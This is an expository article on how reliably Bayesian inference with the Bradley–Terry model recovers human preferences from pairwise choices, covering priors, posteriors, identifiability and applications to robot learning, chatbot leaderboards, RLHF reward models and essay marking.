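# Reliability of Bayesian inference about human preferences from pairwise feedback

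## What does Bayesian inference from pairwise choices do, and what would make it reliable?

Bayesian inference from pairwise feedback estimates what a person wants from their choices between two options, such as two routes for a car, two chatbot answers or two school essays. The method assumes that the choices reflect a reward function, which gives each option a number that is higher for options the person prefers. The analyst can't observe these numbers directly, so they start with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and revise it after each choice. Reward functions that made the choice likely gain probability, and the others lose it. How reliable the revised distribution is depends on the initial distribution, the number of choices observed and whether people choose in the way the method assumes.

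Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are harder for people to provide. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that designers find it hard to write down a reward function for a household robot, and that a learning system may exploit whatever they leave out. Demonstrations need a competent demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Picking the better of two attempts is easier. However, a comparison carries very little information, as Bıyık stresses in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robot learning. A demonstration records an action at every step, while a choice between two options provides at most one bit.

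### The Bradley–Terry model

To treat a choice as evidence about rewards, the analyst needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses A over B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance of choosing either option, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the one with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. People in this model make mistakes, but fewer as the gap between the options widens. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

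Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry model. One of the simplest, due to the statistician I. J. Good, starts from the requirement that odds multiply. If someone picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, they should pick A over C at 6 to 1. We can choose one option as a reference and define each option's reward as the logarithm of its odds against that reference. Because odds multiply, their logarithms add, so the log-odds of any option over any other equal the difference between their rewards, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The requirement that odds multiply is a substantive assumption about how people choose, and real choices can violate it.

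Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability, but under this requirement the model computes all 45 from nine free numbers. In general, n options need n − 1 free numbers instead of n(n − 1)/2 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). An analyst can therefore estimate how often people would choose A over C even if nobody has compared the two, provided that both have been compared with B.

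The ten rewards contain only nine free numbers because choices depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward changes no choice probability, so no amount of choice data can reveal the absolute level. Analysts set the level by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero. The unit does have a behavioural meaning, since a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their rewards differ by one unit.

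### From prior to posterior

Suppose a person has made n comparisons. Write D for the whole record, wᵢ for the option the person chose in comparison i, and lᵢ for the option the person rejected. The prior p(r) is the probability the analyst gives to a reward function r before seeing D. The likelihood is the probability that r assigns to the choices in D:

p(D | r) = σ(r(w₁) − r(l₁)) × σ(r(w₂) − r(l₂)) × … × σ(r(wₙ) − r(lₙ)).

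Multiplying the terms in this way presumes that, once r is fixed, the choices are independent of one another. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

p(r | D) = p(r) × p(D | r) / p(D),

where p(D) is the sum of p(r) × p(D | r) over all candidate reward functions (an integral, if they form a continuum) and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

In a small example with two options, A and B, the analyst considers only −1, 0 and 1 as possible values for the reward difference r(A) − r(B). Each has prior probability 1/3. The person compares A with B four times and chooses A three times.

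| Reward difference | Prior | Chance of choosing A | Likelihood of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.269 | 0.269³ × 0.731 = 0.0142 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.731 | 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.1051 | 0.58 |

The three priors are equal and cancel, so each posterior probability is the corresponding likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 0.1818. The result is the same wherever the single choice of B falls in the sequence, and whether the analyst updates after every answer or once at the end. The evidence weakly favours A. There is still about one chance in three that the person is indifferent and one in thirteen that B is better.

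Users often want a single estimate rather than a full posterior, and they can choose from several. The posterior mean is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50. No candidate has that value, but it is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error under the posterior. The posterior mode is the most probable candidate, here 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value that makes the data most probable, regardless of the prior. Among the three candidates, that is again 1. If every real number is allowed, it is log 3, or about 1.10, the difference at which the model's choice probability equals the observed 75%.

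The posterior mode and the maximum-likelihood choice agree on the three candidates only because the prior was flat. With prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the mode moves to 0 while the maximum-likelihood choice stays at 1. For continuous rewards, the mode can also shift when the analyst rewrites the same model in different coordinates, such as exp(r) instead of r.

More data can change the posterior without changing the point estimate. If the person had chosen A in 300 of 400 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate would still be 1.10, but the posterior probability of candidate 1 would rise from 0.58, its value after four comparisons, to nearly 1. The two methods also give different predictions. After three choices of A in four comparisons, maximum likelihood over all real numbers implies a 75% chance that the person chooses A next, whereas averaging over the posterior gives 62%.

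If the person had chosen A all four times, maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate, because a larger difference would always fit better. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition that rules this out when there are many options. However the options are split into two groups, each group must contain an option that someone preferred at least once to an option in the other. A small or lopsided set of comparisons can easily fail this condition. A proper prior keeps the posterior well defined in such cases, but the posterior then depends a good deal on the prior.

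The arithmetic can be done by hand with three candidates. But when many options have continuous rewards, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral that generally has no closed form, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move through the space of reward functions and sample each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The samples are then used to approximate the posterior.

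### Posteriors and point estimates in use

Robotics researchers have made the most direct use of the explicit posterior. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers which of two simulated manoeuvres they would want a car to perform. The reward was a weighted sum of four hand-written features: lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car. The program started with a uniform prior over the weights and updated it after each answer. For each new question, it chose two sets of weights that were far apart but both probable under the posterior, and showed the driver the best manoeuvre according to each.

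After 100 such questions per person, the researchers tested the learned rewards on 75 new pairs. For 14 of the 15 drivers, adding one more feature, learned by a small neural network, improved the predictions by between 2% and 21%. Four weights were evidently too few to describe most of these people, and tracking uncertainty about those weights could not make up for that. But Katz and colleagues trained the network and readjusted the weights by ordinary gradient descent, so they had no posterior for the richer reward. Bıyık explains that a neural network could in principle serve as the reward function in a Bayesian scheme, but functions with many parameters are difficult to learn this way in practice, so robot learning tends to use simple formulas or Gaussian processes, a type of flexible prior over whole functions.

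Rankings of AI models use the same mathematics, but the options are language models, and each comparison is a vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors cast these votes. Most of these rankings use point estimates. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, follows Chatbot Arena in fitting one score per model by minimising the average prediction error on the votes, which amounts to maximum likelihood. It counts half of all ties as wins for one side and half as wins for the other. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, also fits its scores without regularisation, so nothing acts as a prior.

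*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a Bayesian alternative that places an independent Gaussian prior on each model's score, samples from the posterior and ranks the models by posterior mean. Another Bayesian method, from *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), adds an estimate of each rater's reliability. Its reported gains in robustness need some independent checking because Till Aczel and Lucas Theis did the research while working for Mabyduck, a company that offers rankings of this type.

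Schools face a similar problem when they assess essays by comparative judgement, in which teachers repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of work and a Bradley–Terry model turns their picks into a ranking. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) argue that a maximum-likelihood ranking is not enough when marks can matter a great deal to pupils, because it does not fully describe its own uncertainty. Their Bayesian version gives a distribution over each essay's quality and rank.

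A newer application is personalising generative models. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a library of 16 to 29 small expert models, each trained to do well on one criterion, such as the clarity of a story. A user's choices between outputs produce a posterior over how much that user cares about each criterion, and the posterior mean sets the proportions in which the experts are blended. Before any feedback, the mean is the same for all criteria, so the user gets an even blend.

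The largest application of the Bradley–Terry model, however, does not compute a posterior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers tune language models to human preferences using a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust all the parameters to maximise the average of log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over the recorded choices. This average is the logarithm of the likelihood given above, divided by the number of comparisons. The result is a single reward function that scores every answer to every prompt, with no indication of whether many comparisons support a score or hardly any.

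### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call such an estimate reliable may mean that the posterior converges on the truth as comparisons accumulate, that its intervals contain the truth as often as they should, that it ranks the options correctly, or that decisions based on it turn out well. The three-candidate example shows how an estimate can have some of these properties and lack others.

Convergence, or posterior consistency, is a long-run property. If the true difference is 1, the posterior probability that the difference is 1 approaches certainty as comparisons accumulate. After only four comparisons, a consistent method will still be wrong fairly often. Working out the posterior for every possible outcome of four choices shows that, when the true difference is 1, another candidate has the highest posterior probability in 29% of cases. In 6% of cases that candidate is −1, which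 reverses the preference.

A 90% credible interval holds 90% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is how often such intervals contain the truth over repeated trials. With only three candidates, the counterpart of an interval is the smallest set of candidates that together hold at least 90%. If the person chooses A three times out of four, that set consists of 0 and 1. If the person is truly indifferent, the difference is 0, and the set contains it whatever they choose, so coverage is 100%. But 0 is the most probable candidate only when the choices split two against two, which happens in 37.5% of trials. In the other 62.5%, the posterior mode ranks one option above the other although neither is better. This error does no harm, because someone who is indifferent loses nothing by getting either option.

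The posterior can also get the ordering right but the size of the difference wrong. Suppose the true difference is 2, a value that the analyst left out. The person now chooses A 88% of the time, and as comparisons accumulate the posterior settles on 1, the candidate whose prediction of 73% is closest. Its intervals eventually exclude the true value every time. This error doesn't affect a plain choice between A and B. But if A costs more than B, and the extra cost is worth 1.5 units of reward to this person, then A is the better purchase and an analyst relying on the posterior would recommend B.

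Something similar happens in real rankings. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. On votes not used to fit the model, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters removed roughly half of that error and barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The original scores are therefore good enough for seeing which model leads, but less reliable for a company deciding whether a new version beats the old one often enough to justify switching, because that decision depends on the odds.

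The ranking can also stay accurate when many of the judgements are bad. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the judgements with coin flips, which had little effect on the ranking's accuracy. This is probably because coin flips pull every choice probability towards one half but not past it, so the better option in each pair still wins more often than not. The estimated differences in quality would shrink, however, so anyone who used them to set the gap between two pupils' marks would make it too small.

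Good decisions are the hardest of the four to secure because they depend on things outside the posterior. Shen and colleagues ran personalisation simulations in which the true preference weights came from the same prior that the method assumed. The method's 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25, close to the ideal rate. Intervals around the maximum-likelihood estimate contained them too rarely. But intervals taken from the prior alone, before any comparisons, were about as wide as the posterior's and contained the true weights about as often, so good coverage at this stage did not show that the method had learned much about the user.

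In a separate set of experiments, language models simulated users with particular tastes and judged the outputs of the blended models. With 100 comparisons per user, the blend built from the posterior mean won only 28.4% of decided contests against the blend built from maximum likelihood when the task was to summarise radiology reports. It won 44.7% on image captions and 43.4% on stories. With 500 comparisons the gap narrowed, but maximum likelihood stayed ahead on all three tasks. Maximum likelihood therefore generally produced the outputs that the simulated users preferred, despite its poorer intervals. Part of this reversal may be because the users were not drawn from the assumed prior. The blending may also contribute, because even perfectly accurate weights give the best model only if mixing the experts in proportion to a user's priorities produces what that user likes most. Shen and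 colleagues state this as a separate assumption, which can't be tested using a posterior over the weights, even a well-calibrated one.

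## How much does the choice of prior matter when comparisons are few?

With only a handful of comparisons, the choice of prior can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a person compares A with B five times and chooses A every time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is infinite, as it is for any unanimous record. A proper prior makes the estimate finite, but different priors give very different values.

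For a single pair, the simplest prior is a Beta distribution on the probability that the person chooses A. A Beta(*a*, *a*) prior is equivalent to starting with a flat prior over reward differences and adding *a* imaginary choices of each option to the real ones. After five real choices of A and none of B, the posterior mean of that probability is (5 + *a*)/(5 + 2*a*). Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, discusses three standard values of *a*. With *a* = 1, every choice probability is equally likely beforehand; *a* = 0.5 gives the Jeffreys prior, which favours probabilities near 0 and 1; and *a* = 0 gives the Haldane prior, which is the flat prior over reward differences.

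The table below adds a more cautious Beta prior, with a = 5, and two priors that give each option's reward an independent Gaussian distribution.

| Prior | Chance that the person chooses A next time | Probability that A has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.92 | 99% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.86 | 98% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.67 | 91% |
| Gaussian rewards, standard deviation 1 | 0.82 | 98% |
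| Gaussian rewards, standard deviation 10 | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| Flat on the reward difference | no posterior | no posterior |

Every prior that produces a posterior gives a probability of at least 91% that the person prefers A. The estimated strength of that preference varies much more between priors. An assistant that should stop offering B once the person is at least 80% likely to choose A would stop under four of these priors but not under Beta(5, 5).

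The prior matters less as comparisons accumulate, but its influence fades slowly if the person always chooses the same option. An analyst needs 9 straight choices of A to estimate the chance of A at 95% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), 18 under the uniform prior and 90 under Beta(5, 5). If the person instead chooses A 75 times in 100, the estimate is 0.75 under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 0.73 under Beta(5, 5), so the prior hardly matters, but few projects can ask anyone a hundred questions about one pair.

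Comparisons with other options also reduce the prior's influence. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, C to D and then B to C. The last choice raises the estimate for B, and with it the estimate for A, and lowers the estimates for C and D. The analyst learns that A is probably better than D, although the person never compared them. An isolated pair like the one in the table has no such indirect evidence, so its estimate depends more on the prior.

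### Flat and very wide priors

A flat prior over reward differences gives no posterior after five choices out of five, even though it looks neutral. The posterior density would be proportional to σ(d)⁵, where d is the reward difference. As d grows, this expression approaches 1 instead of falling to zero, so the area under the curve is infinite and no constant can scale it to one. The flat prior is itself improper, meaning that the area under its own curve is also infinite. An improper prior can still produce a usable posterior, but Whelan notes that the flat prior does so exactly when maximum likelihood has a finite solution. The flat prior therefore fails on sparse and lopsided data, for which analysts most need a prior.

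With a proper but extremely wide prior, the prediction can depend on a width that the analyst may have picked without much thought. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference*, explain that wider and wider Gaussian priors approach the flat prior, and that their posteriors approach the flat prior's posterior if that posterior is proper. It is proper after three choices of A in four, so the predicted chance of A settles at 75% as the Gaussian widens. After five choices of A in five it is improper, and the predicted chance keeps rising towards 100% as the Gaussian widens.

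A wide Gaussian prior is also a strong assumption about how people choose. If each reward has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of about 14. A difference of 4.6 is enough for the person to choose the better option 99% of the time. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore assumes that in about three quarters of pairs, the person would choose the same option at least 99% of the time. A single choice of A then raises the predicted chance of A next time from 50% to 94%.

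With a standard deviation of 1, a single choice raises it only to 64%, and the prior probability of such an extreme preference is about 0.1%. The wider prior might suit a mixture of working and broken phones, but it would be a poor choice for competent answers from two chatbots.

In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) describe a related problem that arises even when the evidence is mixed. Suppose an estimate is one standard error above zero, which most researchers would consider weak evidence. Under a flat prior, the true value has an 84% probability of being positive, so the analyst should be willing to bet on it at odds of five to one. Gelman and Yao argue that people who regularly made such bets would lose money, because researchers often study effects no larger than their standard errors. A very weak proper prior hardly changes the 84%. Gelman and Yao suggest that a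 Gaussian prior with a standard deviation about equal to the standard error may be more reasonable, which would lower the probability to 76%.

Preference data often put the estimated reward difference only about one standard error from zero, as when a person chooses A in 9 of 14 comparisons. In that case, a flat prior gives an 87% probability that A is better, and Beta(5, 5) gives 80%. Gelman and Yao's objection to flat priors matters most when the analyst selects options that are close in quality, because the true differences are small. It matters less for pairs drawn at random from a varied collection.

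### What other common priors assume

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, analysts often place Gaussian priors on the weights instead of the rewards. The effect of a given prior width then depends on the number of features. Suppose A and B differ by one unit on every feature, with A ahead on half of them and B ahead on the other half, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1. With two features, the prior probability that the person chooses the same option more than 99% of the time is about 0.1%. With 16 features it is 25%, because the reward difference is the sum of 16 uncertain terms instead of two. An analyst who adds features without narrowing the prior therefore assumes that people choose more consistently.

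A Dirichlet prior on the weights of several objectives has the opposite effect. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so each new objective leaves less weight for the others. If the same example has objectives in place of features, and the Dirichlet prior makes every set of weights equally likely, the person's chance of choosing A could be anywhere from 27% to 73% with two objectives. With 16, it has a 95% probability of lying between about 38% and 62%. An analyst who thinks these chances are too close to 50% can multiply all the rewards by a constant, but must then choose or estimate the constant.

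The Dirichlet prior also assigns zero probability to anyone disliking an objective, such as a reader who wants fewer jokes, so more comparisons can't correct that.

A uniform prior over weights or value functions still makes some choices more probable than others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, adopt one for simplicity in a method that learns how a person values several criteria from a limited number of questions. They note that the posterior tends to stay close to uniform after a few answers. With so few questions, the choice of what to make uniform strongly affects the result.

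A Gaussian process prior, used in robot learning, gives the rewards of any set of options a joint Gaussian distribution in which similar options have strongly correlated rewards. A parameter called the length scale determines how close two options must be to count as similar. In a common version, the rewards of options one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those of options a tenth of that distance apart have a correlation of 0.995. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the prior assigns a 95% probability to the chance of choosing either option in the closer pair being between 45% and 55%.

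With these correlations, the analyst can learn something from a few answers about options the person has never seen. But the assumption that similar options have similar value fails when a small change matters a lot, such as one wrong digit in the dose a medical chatbot recommends.

For rankings, analysts often place the prior on an option's strength, exp(r), rather than on the reward r itself. The chance of choosing A over B is then A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, Caron and Doucet (2010) give each strength an independent Gamma prior and treat every comparison as a race in which stronger options tend to finish sooner. Their sampler alternates between drawing winning times given the current strengths and drawing new strengths given those times. Both draws come from Gamma distributions, which can be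 sampled quickly.

A Gamma distribution has two parameters, the shape and the rate. Changing the rate multiplies every strength by the same constant, which cancels when we divide one strength by the sum of two, so the rate has no effect on the predicted choices. The shape determines how much the strengths vary relative to one another. A Gamma prior with shape a implies a Beta(a, a) prior on the choice probability for any pair. Shape 5 therefore corresponds to the cautious prior in the table, under which five choices out of five gave a prediction of only 67%.

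### Criteria and checks for choosing a prior

Whelan proposes four criteria for priors in the Bradley–Terry model. He has sports ratings in mind, where it would be unfair to favour a team in advance, but the criteria also make sense for preferences:

- Exchanging the labels of two options should make no difference.
- Exchanging wins and losses should reverse the conclusions and do nothing else.
- The prior should be proper.
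- Adding an option that nobody has compared should not change beliefs about the others.

The flat prior meets every criterion except propriety. The Jeffreys prior violates the rule about adding options. With two options, it implies a 25% chance that each will win one of two comparisons. Adding a third option, without comparing it with anything, lowers that chance to about 22%. On a leaderboard that regularly adds AI models, the existing scores could shift slightly before anyone had voted on the new model.

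Gamma priors don't treat wins and losses symmetrically. Whelan shows this for strengths with a Dirichlet distribution, and Caron and Doucet show that independent Gamma strengths have that distribution once each is divided by their total. With three options and a shape of 1, there is a 14% chance that the weakest option is at least a 10-to-1 underdog against the middle one, but under a 5% chance that the strongest is at least a 10-to-1 favourite over the middle one. An analyst who asked people which answer was worse, and gave each answer's "badness" a Gamma prior, could therefore reach somewhat different conclusions from one who asked which was better. The asymmetry fades as the shape increases. It may be realistic for chatbot answers if a few are terrible and the rest are about equally good.

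Gaussian rewards with a common mean and variance satisfy all four criteria. So does a bell-shaped alternative that Whelan derives from the logistic function. It works like giving each option an equal number of extra wins and losses against the same imaginary opponent. However, the criteria do not determine the prior's width, and they rule out some information that an analyst may have good reason to use. For example, a Gaussian process gives similar options similar rewards, so exchanging two labels usually makes a difference. This would be unfair in a football league, but it is useful for predicting which route a passenger will like.

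A prior predictive check can help the analyst choose a width. The analyst draws a set of rewards from the prior, simulates a person's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, repeats this many times and compares the simulated choices with what we already know about people. Suppose each simulated person answers the same question five times. All five answers agree in 88% of cases with Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 10, in 28% with a standard deviation of 1, and in 13% with a Beta(5, 5) prior on the choice probability. If an earlier survey had found that people gave five matching answers to about a third of similar questions, the analyst could rule out the widest prior.

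One such statistic isn't enough, because different priors can make the same predictions about pairs. If we exchange wins and losses in a Gamma prior, its predictions for any single pair stay the same, but the original prior tends to produce options that fall far behind the rest, while the reversed version tends to produce options that are far ahead. The analyst would have to simulate comparisons among at least three options to notice the difference. The check should also rely on knowledge from outside the choices under study, since adjusting the prior to fit those choices uses the same evidence twice. Gelman and Yao add a check on the posterior. If its conclusions make no sense, they conflict with something the analyst already knew, and the analyst should find out which assumption was wrong.

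### How much the prior changes real rankings

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* directly tests prior sensitivity. One of its datasets, ConHa, contains 1,531 comparisons in which 40 people judged the output of eight image-compression methods. The researchers repeatedly resampled these people with replacement and ranked the methods with a plain Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. They used Gamma priors with three shapes and, for each shape, four rates between 0.02 and 2.

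In the table below, top-1 accuracy is the share of samples in which the correct method came first. Kendall's tau measures agreement between whole rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Gamma shape | Top-1 accuracy across the four rates | Kendall's tau across the four rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.4% to 57.7% | 0.907 to 0.911 |
| 20 | 62.0% to 65.1% | 0.908 to 0.911 |
| 100 | 70.4% to 72.8% | 0.900 to 0.907 |

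Varying the prior's rate parameter a hundredfold made little difference, as expected mathematically. The small variation probably comes from random resampling and the rule for stopping the calculation. Its shape parameter strongly affected which method came first but barely changed the ranking as a whole. The effect on first place was smaller in the version that estimates rater reliability, where top-1 accuracy stayed between 73% and 79%.

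A shape of 100 is a very strong prior here. It implies a 95% probability that the choice probability for any pair lies between 43% and 57%, and it carries about as much information about each method's strength as all the comparisons involving that method. A prior this strong moves the order of the estimates towards a count of wins minus losses, with less adjustment for the quality of the opponents. Such a count is probably less sensitive to which people are in the sample.

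ConHa has no independent answer key, so top-1 accuracy there measures how often a sample of the raters picks the same winner as the whole dataset. The higher top-1 figures therefore don't necessarily mean that the ranking was closer to the truth. A second dataset, with 28 compression methods, is more informative because the researchers compared the results with the leaderboard of a public competition. Strengthening the prior by raising its shape from 5 to 100 increased top-1 accuracy there from about 75% to almost 100%, but Kendall's tau fell from 0.92 to about 0.905. The best choice of prior therefore depends on whether the goal is to find the winner or to rank all the methods.

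An analyst can estimate the shape from the data instead of fixing it. Caron and Doucet did this with results from the 2002 NASCAR stock-car season, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that handles full finishing orders. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered, so maximum likelihood gave no finite estimate until analysts removed them. With a prior, Caron and Doucet could have kept all 87.

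The prior also changed the order at the top. P. Jones had entered one race and finished fourth, and maximum likelihood gave him a rating of 2.74. M. Martin had an average finish of about 12th over 36 races and a rating of 0.67. Those ratings make Jones the favourite over Martin at odds of about 8 to 1. The posterior means were 0.11 for Jones and 0.79 for Martin, which make Martin the favourite at about 2 to 1. Jones may have been the better driver, but one race is weak evidence for that.

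Caron and Doucet also tested their approach on 65,053 chess games between 8,631 players, or about 15 games per player. They fitted the model to 95 months of results and predicted the next five. The predictions improved when a prior pulled the ratings towards one another, and improved again when they averaged over the posterior instead of using its mode. When data are sparse, a reasonable prior can therefore improve predictions as well as keep the estimates finite.

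### Priors learned from other people

Starting with little prior information also makes questions less useful. Goldberger and Rudi point out that many of the first pairings from a large pool won't help someone find the best few items, since the evaluator might end up comparing the two worst. They suggest using more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings early on to roughly identify the good items, then using comparisons to rank them.

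If many people have already answered similar questions, the analyst can learn a prior from them instead. A hierarchical model treats each person's reward function as a draw from a population distribution, estimates that distribution from everyone's answers, and uses it as the prior for the next person. Caron and Doucet estimated the shape from all the drivers in much the same way, but they pooled information across options rather than people.

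A prior fitted to the population immediately improves predictions for people with typical tastes. Suppose that 90% of users have a reward difference of 1 in favour of A, and 10% have a difference of 1 in favour of B. The population mean is then 0.8 in favour of A, and the standard deviation is 0.6. With a Gaussian prior that uses these values, the system predicts a 68% probability that a new user will choose A, before asking them anything. The true probability for most users is 73%, and a neutral prior would have given 50%.

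The prior makes inference less accurate for the other 10%, who prefer B. Each of them will choose B in about 73% of comparisons, but the posterior mode will typically favour A until they have made about ten. An app that asks each user five questions would usually get these users' preferences wrong. Its developers might not notice, because average accuracy across all users would still be high.

Part of the trouble in this example is that the Gaussian prior treats the population as one cluster around a typical user. With a prior that has two groups in the correct proportions, the model would typically favour B after about five comparisons instead of ten. But the analyst can build such a prior only if the minority appears in the earlier data, and people who rarely use the app or skip its questions may be missing from it. A wider population distribution would let the model learn faster about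 someone unlike any previous user, but the model would then need more answers from everyone else.

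## When do more comparisons bring the posterior to the true preferences?

More comparisons can correct a poor prior only if they carry information about what the prior got wrong. Some features of a reward function don't affect a person's choices, and others affect only choices the analyst never asks about. For these features, the posterior keeps depending on the prior, however many answers the analyst collects. Statisticians call a reward function identifiable if every other candidate predicts a different choice probability for at least one of the questions asked.

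### What choices can reveal

The absolute level of the rewards is arbitrary, and so is their unit if the model allows for differences in how carefully people choose. Such models usually divide reward differences by a temperature τ, so that a person chooses A over B with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ). Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every choice probability the same. Someone who chooses A 88% of the time may therefore have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose carefully.

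Shen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring each user's weights to sum to one, so that the choices can determine the temperature. But the weights then can't show whether one user cares more about the outcome than another.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the analyst can learn the scale from choices if some comparisons include a known margin in the same unit as the rewards. When comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, the reward differences cancel, leaving only the margins divided by the scale. If the margins do not cancel too, the analyst can calculate the scale from what remains. An analyst who measures rewards in euros could in principle create a margin by attaching a €5 voucher to one option.

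A person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a person never chose the worse option, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of the options, from comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise, which also reveal how far apart the options are. Many other kinds of noise don't reveal these distances. For example, if a person picks the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the gap, their choices reveal only the order.

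The analyst also needs a chain of comparisons between any two options they want to rank. This means that a graph with options as dots and comparisons as lines between them must be connected. Fang and colleagues state that a connected graph is enough to identify the Bradley–Terry rewards, given one convention to set their level.

Suppose a person compares A with B and C with D thousands of times, but never compares A or B with C or D. The answers show that A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and that C and D are equal. If the four rewards have independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior probability that A is better than C is 84%. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 54%. More comparisons within the pairs will never make these two probabilities converge.

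Shared features can connect the groups. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) shows that a reward built from features can be identifiable even when the graph is disconnected. Suppose flats A and B differ only in size, while C and D differ only in noise. Comparing A with B and C with D reveals how much the person values space and quiet, so the analyst can rank A against C if the flats have no other relevant features. This assumes that an extra square metre is worth the same in every flat.

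Reward models for chatbots rely heavily on such assumptions, because most answers appear in only one or two comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that these models' scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the gap between a poem's score and a program's score comes from the form of the model rather than from people's choices.

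### Directions that no comparison probes

Shen and colleagues prove a more general result, their Proposition 1, for rewards that are weighted sums of several criteria. They split a user's weights into a part that affects the predicted answers to the questions asked and a part that does not. The likelihood depends only on the probed part. Provided that the prior treats the weights and the temperature as independent, this gives

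p(unprobed part | probed part, D) = p(unprobed part | probed part).

In other words, if we already knew the probed part, the comparisons would tell us nothing more about the rest.

The overall estimate of an unprobed weight can still change. Suppose a user compares stories that differ in clarity and humour but are always equally original. The prior makes every set of three weights equally likely, so the weight on originality has a mean of 1/3. For simplicity, assume the analyst knows the temperature.

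If the answers eventually show that the user weights clarity and humour equally, the weight on originality can still be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and its mean rises to 1/2. If the answers instead show that clarity's weight exceeds humour's by 0.8, the weight on originality must lie between 0 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1. The estimate changes in both cases because the weights must sum to one, although no comparison tested originality. An analyst who saw the second interval might wrongly conclude that the user had expressed a view on originality.

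The proposition also limits how much a few comparisons can cover. L criteria give L − 1 independent directions, and each comparison probes at most one new direction. Shen and colleagues used libraries of 16 criteria for stories, 21 for image captions and 29 for radiology reports. After 10 comparisons, at least 5 of the 15 directions remain unprobed for stories, 10 of 20 for captions and 18 of 28 for radiology reports. This is probably one reason the posterior intervals in their simulations were about as wide as the prior intervals at that stage.

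The number of questions is a poor measure of how much the analyst has learned. Asking the same question a hundred times gives information about only one combination of the user's preference weights. Different questions can have almost the same limitation if, for example, the clearer story in each pair is nearly always the funnier one too. The analyst can then estimate the combined weight on clarity and humour well, but learns little about how the user would trade one for the other.

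### Separating rewards from the choice rule

So far, the analyst has known the rule that turns rewards into choices. One alternative to the Bradley–Terry model's logistic rule comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In his model, each option's perceived value varies between judgements according to a Gaussian distribution, and the person chooses whichever option seems better at the time. The chance of choosing A over B is then Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit of reward depends on the amount of variation.

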